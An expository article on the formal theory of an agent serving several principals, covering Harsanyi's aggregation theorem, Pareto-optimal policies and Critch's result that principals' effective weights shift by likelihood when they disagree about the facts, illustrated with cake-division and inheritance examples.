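# Serving Several Principals with Different Beliefs and Values: The Formal Results

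## What does it mean to serve several people optimally, and what follows if they agree on the facts?

Decision theorists and welfare economists study how one decision-maker, the agent, ought to act on behalf of several people, the principals. For example, the agent might be a trustee who looks after a house that two siblings have inherited. One sibling wants to live there, the other wants to sell, and they may also disagree about where house prices are going. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a household robot that works for a married couple. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) also considers larger cases, in which companies or states together build or buy an AI system and want to know how far it will favour each of them.

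Principals can differ in what they want and in what they expect to happen. When they differ only in what they want, the central result is the aggregation theorem, which Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Roughly, if an agent chooses consistently under risk and never departs from preferences that all its principals share, it must be maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that stay the same whatever happens. Much of the later work on agents with several principals starts from this theorem and drops one of its assumptions.

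### Utilities, priors and policies

Each principal has a utility function and a prior. The utility function assigns every outcome a number based on the principal's preferences between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give an example in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, in which someone likes bananas best and coconuts least. We set the utility of a banana to 1 and that of a coconut to 0. If this person is indifferent between a strawberry and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, the strawberry has utility 0.7. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

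John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that such a scale exists for anyone whose preferences over gambles obey a few axioms. The person must be able to rank any two gambles, and the rankings must be transitive. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two gambles must not reverse their order (independence), and no outcome may be so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else (continuity). The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so multiplying every number by 10 and adding 3 gives a scale that represents the same preferences.

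A principal's prior is the set of probabilities they hold before the agent has observed anything. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a lottery over actions, for every history of observations and actions. Critch and Russell write each principal's view of the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of acting in stages on incomplete observations of a changing state. The POMDPs share the same actions, observations and number of steps, so any policy can be applied in all of them, but their probabilities and utilities may differ. Each principal *j* can then use their own probabilities and utilities to calculate the expected utility E*ⱼ*[U*ⱼ*; π] of any policy π.

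A policy is Pareto-optimal in the strong sense if no alternative raises one principal's expected utility without lowering another's. It is Pareto-optimal in the weak sense if no alternative is better for every principal. The principals judge policies *ex ante*, before the agent has seen or done anything. Suppose a robot gives Alice a whole cake and has a biscuit left over that only Bob would eat. Throwing the biscuit away is weakly optimal, because Alice already has the most she can get and no alternative helps them both. It is not strongly optimal, because giving Bob the biscuit would help him without hurting Alice. Critch and Russell define Pareto-optimality in the strong sense, which is the usual meaning of the term.

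### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's premises concern the agent's own preferences. In the modern statement that Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give, each principal ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, and so does the agent. A lottery carries its probabilities with it, as a roulette wheel does, so everyone uses the same ones. The remaining premise is Pareto indifference: whenever all the principals are indifferent between two lotteries, the agent is too. Then, whichever utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ one picks to represent the principals and U to represent the agent, there are constants such that for every lottery *p*

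U(*p*) = a₁U₁(*p*) + … + aₙUₙ(*p*) + b.

The same weights a₁, …, aₙ apply to every lottery. In reinforcement learning terms, as Pitis notes, they do not depend on the state or the policy.

The proof is short. For each lottery, write down the list of the principals' expected utilities. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same list have the same value for the agent, so the agent's utility is some function *f* of the list. Now let a coin with bias α decide between two lotteries whose lists are *x* and *y*. Expected utilities average under this kind of mixing, for the principals and for the agent alike, and therefore

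f(α*x* + (1 − α)*y*) = αf(*x*) + (1 − α)f(*y*).

The lists form a convex set, meaning that every average of two lists is also the list of some lottery. A function that satisfies this equation on a convex set must be a weighted sum plus a constant. *A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995) proves the general version, which covers any vector-valued function that has a convex range and satisfies a Pareto-like condition linking one component to the others.

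Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an argument for adding up utilities that needs almost no algebra. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and neither cares for coconuts. The agent can offer them one of two gambles on a fair coin. In the shared-luck gamble, heads brings both of them their favourite fruit and tails brings each a coconut. In the opposed-luck gamble, heads brings Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails brings Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so both are indifferent between the gambles, and the agent must be too. If the agent's utility for two coconuts is set at zero, half the utility of pleasing both equals half the utility of pleasing only Ann plus half the utility of pleasing only Bob. The utility of pleasing both is therefore the sum of the utilities of pleasing each alone.

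Egalitarians will object to this step, because Ann and Bob always end up equally well off under shared luck and never do under opposed luck. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, grants that someone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has a principled reason to reject Pareto conditions on gambles. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to an AI meant to serve everyone, argues instead that the axioms are so basic that an intuition in favour of an extra term for equality should give way to them. That seems too quick in ethics, where the axioms are themselves disputed. But the egalitarian objection has less force for a trustee or a household robot. If Ann and Bob dislike unequal outcomes, their utility functions already reflect this, so they are not indifferent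 between the gambles. The conflict arises only when the agent cares about equality and neither principal does.

Pareto indifference leaves the signs of the weights open. An agent with a single principal satisfies it perfectly by always wanting the exact opposite of what the principal wants. Pitis chooses this weak condition on purpose, so that the agent may count a sociopath's preferences negatively. Stronger conditions give more familiar results, which Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, collects from John Weymark's work:

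| Added condition on the agent | Weights |
|---|---|
| None beyond Pareto indifference | Any sign |
| If every principal finds *p* at least as good as *q*, so does the agent | Zero or positive |
| The same, and if at least one of them also finds *p* strictly better, so does the agent | Can all be positive |

So only the last condition, strong Pareto, guarantees everyone a positive weight. Harsanyi used only the indifference version in his 1955 proof and suggested a stronger one in a footnote. The weights are unique, up to a common factor, if each principal prefers one lottery to another in some pair where everyone else is indifferent. Otherwise they may not be unique. For instance, if two principals have identical utility functions, shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change what the agent does.

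Real agents will meet the Pareto conditions only roughly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if an agent violates them by no more than a fixed margin, its utility function stays within half that margin of some weighted sum of the principals' utilities.

### The same result for policies

Someone commissioning a robot may not care whether its preferences are orderly, and may ask only that no available policy be better for the principals. This requirement also leads to weighted sums, because of the same convexity. Critch and Russell give the example of a robot that can give a whole cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or split it equally between them. Each gets utility 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Suppose for now that Alice and Bob agree on all the facts about the cake.

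| Policy | Alice | Bob | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 | 21 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| Fair coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. Critch and Russell assume that the agent may choose at random between policies at the start and then follow the chosen one to the end. Mixing two policies produces every point on the line between them, so the achievable points fill a convex shape, here a triangle with corners at (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30). The coin toss for the whole cake lies at (15, 15), on the lower edge, and both Alice and Bob do better with half each, at (20, 20). The Pareto-optimal policies lie along the two upper edges.

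Through any point on that upper boundary, one can draw a straight line that has the entire shape on one side. The line's slope gives a pair of weights, and the point maximises the sum of expected utilities with those weights. Critch and Russell call this result the Polytope Lemma, a polytope being a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. In the cake case, halving is best whenever Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds. Above two thirds she gets the whole cake, and below one third Bob does. At exactly two thirds, halving and giving Alice the whole cake tie at 20, and so does every mixture of the two, such as a coin toss that yields (25, 10). To carry out that mixture, an agent needs an instruction for breaking ties as well as the weights.

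Critch and Russell's lemma allows a principal's weight to be zero, so it doesn't guarantee Pareto-optimality as they define it. If Bob's weight is zero, binning the biscuit scores as well as giving it to him. Non-negative weights therefore guarantee only weak Pareto-optimality. Requiring strictly positive weights guarantees strong Pareto-optimality, and on a polytope this excludes no strongly optimal point, because each one maximises some weighted sum whose weights are all strictly positive.

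### What the weights mean

The theorem does not determine the weights. In the cake case, every pair of positive weights leads to a Pareto-optimal policy, including pairs under which Bob never gets any cake, so Pareto-optimality does not guarantee fairness.

A weight also has no meaning until someone fixes the units of utility. If we multiply Bob's numbers by ten, half a cake counts 200 for him and a whole one 300, but his preferences don't change. With equal weights, the robot now scores halving the cake at 110 and giving Bob all of it at 150, so Alice gets nothing. Restoring the old behaviour requires cutting Bob's weight relative to Alice's to a tenth of what it was. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning without a way of comparing one person's utility with another's.

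Harsanyi had a companion argument that seems to give equal weights. He imagined an impartial observer who has the same chance of turning out to be any member of the group, and derived a plain average, with a weight of 1/*n* for each of the *n* members. But Mongin and Pivato point out that one can multiply a member's utility scale by any positive factor and divide the weight by the same factor without changing the result, so the equality is only as meaningful as the choice of scales. Relative utilitarianism, by convention, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. This fixes the units, but it treats a sibling who is mildly attached to the family house as having as much at stake as one who is desperate to keep it. In 1955 Harsanyi accepted that different observers would use different weights, and Mongin and Pivato regret that he later abandoned this view. In practice,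 the siblings' weights will depend on the terms of the will, and the couple's on whatever bargain they strike when they buy the robot.

### Does the sum measure welfare?

Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Harsanyi offered his theorem as a justification of this view, but Amartya Sen, and later Weymark, replied that he had proved something else. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is only one of many functions that represent a person's preferences. Its cube or its exponential ranks every gamble in the same order. The original differs from these in that the utility it assigns to a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, and this property reflects the person's attitude to risk.

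In the cake example, Alice's utilities of 20 for half a cake and 30 for a whole one mean that she is indifferent between half a cake for certain and a two-in-three chance of the whole. They do not establish that half a cake does her two thirds as much good. Suppose that well-being, for both people, is the square of utility, so that half a cake gives 400 and a whole one gives 900. Their choices among gambles would stay the same, but total well-being would be 800 if they shared the cake and 900 if one of them took it all. A utilitarian would therefore give the whole cake to one person, while the robot with equal weights would still cut it in half.

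Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede to Sen that the theorem supports utilitarianism only with the further premise that utility rises linearly with well-being. They still find the theorem important without that premise, because it links the correct attitude toward risk to the correct attitude toward inequality. The sum is utilitarian if people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, and it gives priority to the worse off if they should be cautious, as in the squared example.

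Greaves gives a bolder reply: she doubts the objection's assumption that there is a fact about whether half a cake does Alice two thirds as much good as a whole one, or four ninths. On her account, words like "well-being" had no settled scale of amounts before decision theory, just as calling one box twice the size of another could refer to the length of its sides, the area of a face or its volume. Harsanyi proposed a way of making "well-being" precise and then proved that utilitarianism, made precise in that way, is true. Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that he had shown this only for a weighted sum of well-being and not for the plain sum.

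Her reply works as long as no rival scale has a better claim to measure well-being. One rival scale counts just-noticeable differences of pleasure, and another uses how many years in one condition a person would trade for a year in another. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They argue that the critics have shown only that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility might fail to measure welfare, though some critics write as if they had shown that it does fail. Additional axioms can link utility to welfare, and each set of axioms needs to be judged on its merits. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) supply one such addition. They start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and assume that it extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Harsanyi's sum is then a weighted variant of the utilitarian one. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*,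 allows that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but does not accept that it rescues Harsanyi's interpretation.

An agent's designer can leave most of this unresolved. The Pareto conditions refer only to what the principals prefer, so a policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative improves on it by those preferences, whether or not the numbers measure welfare. The dispute matters when someone argues that a particular set of weights is fair because it counts everyone's welfare equally.

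### The assumption of shared probabilities

The convexity argument for policies shows that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π], where each expectation uses that principal's own prior. This holds even if the principals agree on nothing. If their priors are the same, the two expectations are a single expectation E, and the sum becomes E[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂; π]. The agent can then behave like one person with the common prior and the utility function w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. It updates on what it sees in the ordinary way, and the weights stay fixed.

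Agreement also removes any reason to let the division of the cake depend on an irrelevant fact. Suppose the cake may be red or green, neither Alice nor Bob cares which, and both are 90% sure it is red. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, Alice's expected utility is 27 and Bob's is 3. If the robot instead ignores the colour, gives Alice the whole cake with probability 85% and otherwise halves it between them, Alice's expected utility rises to 28.5 and Bob's stays at 3.

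Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are given, from uncertainty, where people have to supply their own. Mongin and Pivato illustrate risk with a roulette wheel and uncertainty with a horse race. Harsanyi's theorem applies to risk. The siblings face uncertainty and forecast house prices differently, so E₁ and E₂ are different expectations that no longer merge into one, which is why the fixed weights fail.

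## How must an agent's priorities change when its principals disagree on the facts?

When principals expect different things to happen, they can all prefer a policy that works like a bet between them, and an agent with fixed priorities cannot carry out such a policy. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) showed that the agent must instead multiply each principal's initial weight by a likelihood, the probability that this principal's prior gave to what the agent has since observed. Influence over the agent therefore shifts toward the principals who predicted better. Critch and Russell restated the theorem with a stricter definition of Pareto-optimality. Desai, Critch and Russell proved it again in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) and added a small simulation.

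### A bet on the colour of a cake

As before, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get utility 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it, whatever its colour. But now Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, while Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Each knows what the other believes, and neither changes their mind because of it. The robot will see the cake before dividing it.

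If the robot always cuts the cake in half, both get 20. Alice could propose a trade in which she takes Bob's half if the cake is red and gives him hers if it is green. By her reckoning, this brings a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 20, which is worth 9 − 2 = 7 to her. Bob reckons the same way about green, so the trade is worth 7 to him too. The resulting policy gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour. Critch and Russell calculate what it is worth beforehand:

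Alice: 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

Bob: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27

When both were 90% sure of red, the same policy was worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and the robot could do better by ignoring the colour. So the colour is worth acting on only because Alice and Bob disagree about it. Critch and Russell compare this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer may not otherwise affect the two bettors, but whoever holds the stakes has to look it up.

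The calculation is the same when the disagreement concerns something other than the cake itself, because the only probability it uses is that of what the robot observes. In Critch's version, Alice and Bob disagree about whether the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red or a green tint.

### Why no fixed weight is enough

Critch and Russell's Proposition 1 shows that a robot with fixed weights cannot get 27 for both Alice and Bob. Such a robot looks at the cake and then maximises *r* times Alice's utility plus (1 − *r*) times Bob's, with the same *r* whatever the colour. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*r*, halving it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − *r*). None of these scores depends on the colour, so the robot treats red and green cakes alike unless two actions tie for the highest score.

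| Alice's fixed weight *r* | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Halves it or gives Bob all of it | At most 20 | At least 20 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Halves it | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Halves it or gives Alice all of it | At least 20 | At most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

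In every row, somebody expects 20 or less. The ties need care, because the robot could use the colour to break them. At *r* = 1/3, for example, it could halve a red cake and give Bob all of a green one, which is worth 18 to Alice and 29 to Bob. But the most Alice can get at this weight is 20, when the robot always halves the cake, so no way of breaking the tie brings her to 27. (Both 2017 papers have a slip here: they place Alice's maximum where Bob always gets everything.)

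Some fixed-weight policies are still Pareto-optimal under the proposition. Giving Alice the cake whatever its colour is one, since no other policy gets her to 30. Fixed weights are wasteful when the robot is supposed to compromise, because it then halves the cake when both Alice and Bob would rather bet on its colour.

### Sorting the sum by colour

Even when beliefs differ, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises *w* times the utility that Alice expects beforehand plus (1 − *w*) times the utility that Bob expects, for some *w*. Let A(red) be Alice's utility from what the robot does with a red cake, and define A(green), B(red) and B(green) in the same way. The sum is

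*w*[0.9 A(red) + 0.1 A(green)] + (1 − *w*)[0.1 B(red) + 0.9 B(green)].

Now collect the terms by colour instead of by person:

[0.9*w* A(red) + 0.1(1 − *w*) B(red)] + [0.1*w* A(green) + 0.9(1 − *w*) B(green)].

The robot's choice for a red cake affects only the first bracket, so it can maximise the two brackets separately. In the first bracket, each person's initial weight is multiplied by their probability of red, which gives Alice 0.9*w* and Bob 0.1(1 − *w*). The initial weights, or Pareto weights, never change, but the effective weights, which govern the robot's choice once it has seen the cake, depend on the colour.

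If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their effective weights become 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to sum to one. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, Alice's and Bob's numbers are swapped. The robot therefore carries out the bet, giving the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green.

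With milder disagreement, the robot would not hand over the whole cake. Suppose the initial weights are equal and each person gives probability *p* to their own colour. Whoever turns out to be right then has an effective weight of *p*, and the robot gives that person the whole cake only if *p* is above 2/3. Otherwise it halves the cake. Alice and Bob find the bet attractive under the same condition, since 30*p* must be more than 20.

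With 90% beliefs, the initial weights can be quite unequal without changing the policy. The robot gives Alice all of a red cake if her effective weight is more than twice Bob's, which means 0.9*w* > 0.2(1 − *w*), or *w* > 2/11. Similarly, it gives Bob all of a green cake if *w* < 9/11.

| Alice's initial weight *w* | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
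| 1/19 to 2/11 | Halved | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | All to Alice | Halved | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

So Alice and Bob could bargain hard over whether her weight should be 20% or 80% and end up with the same robot.

### The general theorem

Most agents make many observations, and their actions affect what they observe next. The general proof uses the same idea as the cake calculation, but it needs a way to keep track of every possible sequence of actions and observations.

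The model represents each principal's outlook as a POMDP, which gives the probability of each starting state, how likely each action is to change one state into another, and how likely each observation is in each state. Principals may even disagree about which states are possible. Each utility function applies to the whole sequence of states and does not have to be a sum of rewards for the separate steps. The goal is again to maximise w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π].

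We can next treat this sum as the expected utility of a single imaginary person. Suppose a coin toss before the start decides whose outlook is real. With probability w₁, the world works the way Alice thinks it does and only her utility counts, and with probability w₂, the same is true for Bob. The agent never sees the result, which stays fixed. In the cake case with equal weights, one possible world produces red cakes 90% of the time and rewards the robot for feeding Alice, while the other produces green cakes 90% of the time and rewards it for feeding Bob.

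Critch calls this combined problem a POMDP mixture. Each of its states is a pair (*j*, *s*), where *j* records how the coin fell and *s* is a state from principal *j*'s model. An agent facing the mixture has expected utility w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π], so the policies that are optimal for it are exactly the ones that maximise the weighted sum. (In the formal definition in both 2017 papers, the observation probabilities carry an extra factor for the coin. That factor has to go, because the starting state already accounts for the coin.)

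The mixture is an ordinary decision problem for one person, so the agent can solve it backwards, by Bellman's principle of optimality. The agent works out the best last action for every possible history, then the best second-to-last action given those last actions, and so on back to the start. At each history *h*, it picks the action with the highest expected utility given *h*.

After seeing *h*, the agent still doesn't know how the coin fell, but it has some evidence. Let L*ⱼ*(*h*) be the likelihood for principal *j*, meaning the probability that *j*'s prior gave to the observations in *h*, given the actions the agent took. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin picked principal *j* is

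w*ⱼ*L*ⱼ*(*h*) / [w₁L₁(*h*) + w₂L₂(*h*)].

This is also principal *j*'s effective weight. The agent's own actions don't count as evidence about the coin, because the same policy generates them either way. The denominator is the same for every action, so we can drop it. At each history *h*, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

w₁L₁(*h*) E₁[U₁ | *h*, *a*] + w₂L₂(*h*) E₂[U₂ | *h*, *a*].

Each expectation uses that principal's own model, updated on *h*, and assumes that the agent keeps following its policy afterwards. With more than two principals, each has one such term.

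Following this rule at every history guarantees the highest weighted sum, but a Pareto-optimal policy has to follow it only at histories the policy can reach. What the agent would do after an action it never takes doesn't affect anyone's expected utility. The three papers therefore slightly overstate the result when they present a policy as Pareto-optimal if and only if it follows the rule at every history.

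If the principals share all their beliefs, their likelihoods are always equal and cancel, leaving Harsanyi's rule with fixed weights. The weights also stay fixed if the principals disagree about other things but agree on the probabilities of whatever the agent will observe. For example, two siblings might assign the same probabilities to the price reports their trustee will read but disagree about what will happen to the house after the trust ends. Their weights would never change, but the trustee would still have to judge each sibling's interests by that sibling's own expectations.

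When the agent makes several observations, the likelihoods multiply. Suppose one sibling wants to live in the house and thinks prices have an 80% chance of rising in any quarter, while the other wants to sell and puts the chance at 40%. They start with equal weights. Each quarter of rising prices doubles the first sibling's weight relative to the second's, so after two such quarters the first sibling has 80% of the weight. If prices then fall, which the first sibling gave a 20% chance and the second a 60% chance, the ratio drops from 4:1 to 4:3, and the first sibling's share falls to 57%.

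Economists had noticed something similar earlier. In *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Beker and Espino (2007) studied an economy of Bayesian agents with different priors. They noted that Pareto-optimal allocations there typically depend on history and proposed a recursive way to describe them. Critch's theorem covers an agent that can take any kind of action, whatever its principals' utility functions.

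### How to read the changing weights

In Critch's interpretation of the theorem, each observation settles a bet between the principals. In his example, Alice puts the chance that the Four Horsemen turn up tomorrow at 90%, while Bob puts it at only 20%. If they start with equal weights and the Horsemen do appear, Alice's effective weight rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If they don't, Bob's rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

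A betting pool gives the same numbers. Each principal stakes their whole weight, dividing it among the possible observations in proportion to how likely they think each one is. Alice stakes 0.45 on the Horsemen appearing and 0.05 on their staying away, and Bob stakes 0.1 and 0.4. The principals then split the pool in proportion to what they staked on the observation that occurs. If the Horsemen appear, Alice gets 0.45/0.55 of the pool, again 82%.

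Bayes' rule adjusts the principals' weights whether or not the change affects what the agent does. In the cake problem, moving Alice's effective weight from 0.5 to 0.6 changes nothing, since the robot halves the cake either way, while moving it from 0.66 to 0.67 gets her the whole cake. A gambler who staked influence over the robot and cared only about cake would take these thresholds into account. The principals' situation is less puzzling because they never place separate bets. They agree to a policy as a whole, and the changing weights describe that policy, so a shift in weight that changes no action makes nobody worse off.

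The bets can also give an agent reason to find out things that none of its principals care about. Suppose the cake comes in a closed box, and the robot can divide it without seeing the colour. If the robot doesn't look, with equal weights it halves the cake, and Alice and Bob each expect a utility of 20. If it looks first, it can settle the bet, and they each expect 27. Alice and Bob would therefore each give up as much as 7 units of utility to have the robot look, even though neither cares about the colour itself.

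Critch also considers taking the hidden coin more literally, as a fact about both how the world works and what is worth wanting. He calls this fact a fiction and says that people often regard mixing "is" and "ought" this way as a type error. For example, the fact that Alice is right about the colour is no reason to think she deserves cake. Still, he suggests that someone who unknowingly acted on such a mixture might experience a change of weights as finding the answer to a moral question. The theorem does not depend on this speculation about psychology.

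The theorem does depend on the link between each principal's beliefs and that same principal's utility. If a designer averaged Alice's and Bob's beliefs to get a 50% chance of red, and separately averaged their utility functions, the robot would halve the cake whatever it saw, and both would be back at 20.

### Zero weights and two definitions of Pareto-optimality

Critch, and later Desai and colleagues, define Pareto-optimality in the weak sense, which requires only that no alternative be better for everyone. Critch and Russell use the strong sense. All three papers allow a weight of zero, which fits only the weak definition.

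If Bob's initial weight is zero, his term disappears from the formula at every history, so the new rule still lets the robot bin the biscuit that only he would eat. Zero weights can cause the same problem outside sequential decisions. *“Near” Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020) gives a case in which some outcomes that maximise one person's utility alone are not Pareto-optimal. Strictly positive weights always lead to a Pareto-optimal outcome.

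Requiring every initial weight to be positive repairs Critch and Russell's version, because with finite lists of states, actions and observations, the set of achievable utilities has flat sides. If the robot may cut the cake anywhere, the boundary can be curved, and the repair can then fail because some Pareto-optimal outcomes maximise a weighted sum only if somebody's weight is zero. But Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved in 1953 that outcomes that maximise a sum with strictly positive weights come as close to these as one likes.

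An effective weight can still fall to zero later on. If Bob is completely certain that the cake is green, his likelihood for a red one is zero, and a robot that sees a red cake may throw away his biscuit. Even the strong definition allows this, because Bob judges the policy beforehand, when he is sure that the cake will not be red.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof requires that the agent can choose between policies at random at the start. Suppose the colour doesn't matter and half a cake is worth only 12. If the robot can't randomise, halving is Pareto-optimal, because each alternative leaves somebody with nothing. But no weights would make it halve the cake, since giving the whole cake to the person with the larger weight always scores at least 15. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) describes the same limitation of weighted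 sums in engineering design. If the robot can toss a coin for the whole cake, each person expects 15, so halving is no longer Pareto-optimal.

The agent also needs a full memory. A robot that sees the cake in the morning but forgets its colour by the evening cannot settle the bet. The agent doesn't have to store the raw record, though, if it keeps the effective weights and each principal's updated beliefs.

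A more demanding assumption is that, when the principals commission the agent, they have common knowledge of one another's beliefs and have finished revising their own. The algebra works for any pair of priors, but this assumption ensures that the priors in the formula are the ones Alice and Bob still hold once each knows what the other thinks. If Alice suspects that Bob is keen to bet on green because he has already seen the cake, she should revise her own beliefs, and the bet will no longer look worth 27 to her.

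In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch answered the objection that lasting disagreement is irrational. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem implies that people who start from a common prior and have common knowledge of each other's current beliefs cannot disagree. Critch replied that real people have no common prior and rarely know exactly what they disagree about. The second point is also awkward for his own theorem, which assumes that the principals do know this. A footnote in the 2017 papers relaxes the assumption somewhat, requiring only that the principals have reached a persistent disagreement that the agent cannot mediate.

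The agent must also receive accurate reports of those beliefs. The machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) published its referees' reports on the paper by Desai and colleagues. One referee doubted that the principals would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough. Another thought the rule removes the incentive to cheat, because principals benefit from supplying a model that fits the observations. Critch had listed honest reporting as an unsolved problem, and the cake example supports his view.

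Suppose the initial weights are equal and Alice reports her beliefs honestly, but Bob claims to be only 50% sure of green. After a red cake, the effective weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, which gives Alice 64%, just under two thirds, so the robot halves the cake. After a green cake, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.1 in Bob's favour, and he gets all of it. By pretending to be unsure, Bob gets half the cake if he is wrong and still gets all of it if he is right. By his real beliefs, this is worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 to him, compared with 27 if he tells the truth. Alice's expected utility falls from 27 to 18.

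The theorem also doesn't account for what the principals could get without a deal. Serving Alice alone is Pareto-optimal, but Bob would never agree to it. In the interview, Critch said he cares about Pareto-optimality because a plan that wastes possible gains is more likely to give someone less than they could get elsewhere. If Alice and Bob could each buy a small cake worth 22, they would refuse to share a robot that always halves the cake but accept one that bets. His larger concern is that states might race to build separate AI systems if they can't agree on how to share one.

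Weights alone may not be enough to meet both sides' fallback options. When Alice's initial weight is exactly 9/11, the robot is indifferent between the bet, worth 27 to each, and a policy worth 29 to Alice and 18 to Bob. If Bob has a fallback worth 20, he would reject the second policy, so the robot needs a further instruction to choose something he would accept. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the boundary becomes curved and such ties disappear.

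One of the NIPS referees raised the more basic objection that people often prefer a fair policy to a Pareto-optimal one that treats them unfairly. Including a dislike of unequal outcomes in the utilities partly answers this. With equal weights and 90% beliefs, the robot bets only if Alice and Bob value half a cake at less than 27. If they valued it at 28, because each would hate to see the other go without, the robot would halve the cake. This doesn't help a principal who dislikes the procedure itself or who didn't understand the bet. Critch told Filan that he doesn't regard the result as a recommendation, and that he worries about people unwittingly agreeing to a formula that looks excellent to each of them and then harms those whose beliefs were wrong.

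Finally, the principals have to commit before the agent observes anything. Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob can see it too, and he would now much rather have half than nothing. If whoever lost the bet could always insist on half, the robot would halve every cake, and Alice and Bob would each expect 20 instead of 27. Critch and Russell think that contracts which make such bets explicit could be more attractive to everyone who signs them, provided the signatories are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

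## What becomes of the principal whose predictions prove wrong?

One look at the cake settles the bet between Alice and Bob. An agent that keeps observing settles a small bet with each observation, so a principal whose forecasts are slightly worse than another's keeps losing influence on average and can end up with almost none. Economists have proved much the same result for markets, where traders lose wealth rather than influence. In both settings, the loser may at some point do better by leaving.

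### How fast the weights move

Likelihoods multiply from one observation to the next, so their logarithms add up. After the observations *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ, the log of the ratio between two principals' effective weights is

log(w₁/w₂) + log[P₁(*o*₁)/P₂(*o*₁)] + … + log[P₁(*o*ₜ)/P₂(*o*ₜ)],

where each probability takes the earlier observations into account. Suppose the observations are independent, *p*(*s*) is the true probability of observation *s*, and the principals believe *q*₁(*s*) and *q*₂(*s*). Each new term then adds D(*p*, *q*₂) − D(*p*, *q*₁) on average, where

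D(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) log[*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)], summed over all possible observations *s*.

This quantity is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler distance, between the truth and a forecast. It is zero if the forecast is exactly right, positive if it is wrong, and infinite if it rules out something that can happen.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Alice says 0.6 and Bob says 0.5. Alice's relative entropy is zero, and Bob's, in natural logarithms, is 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020. If they start with equal weights and the coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, the log of the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is about 2.01, so her weight is about 7.5 times his.

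Luck still matters at this stage. Bob would be ahead with 55 heads or fewer, which has about an 18% chance of happening. After 1,000 tosses, his chance of being ahead is below one in a thousand, and a typical ratio is more than 500 million to one.

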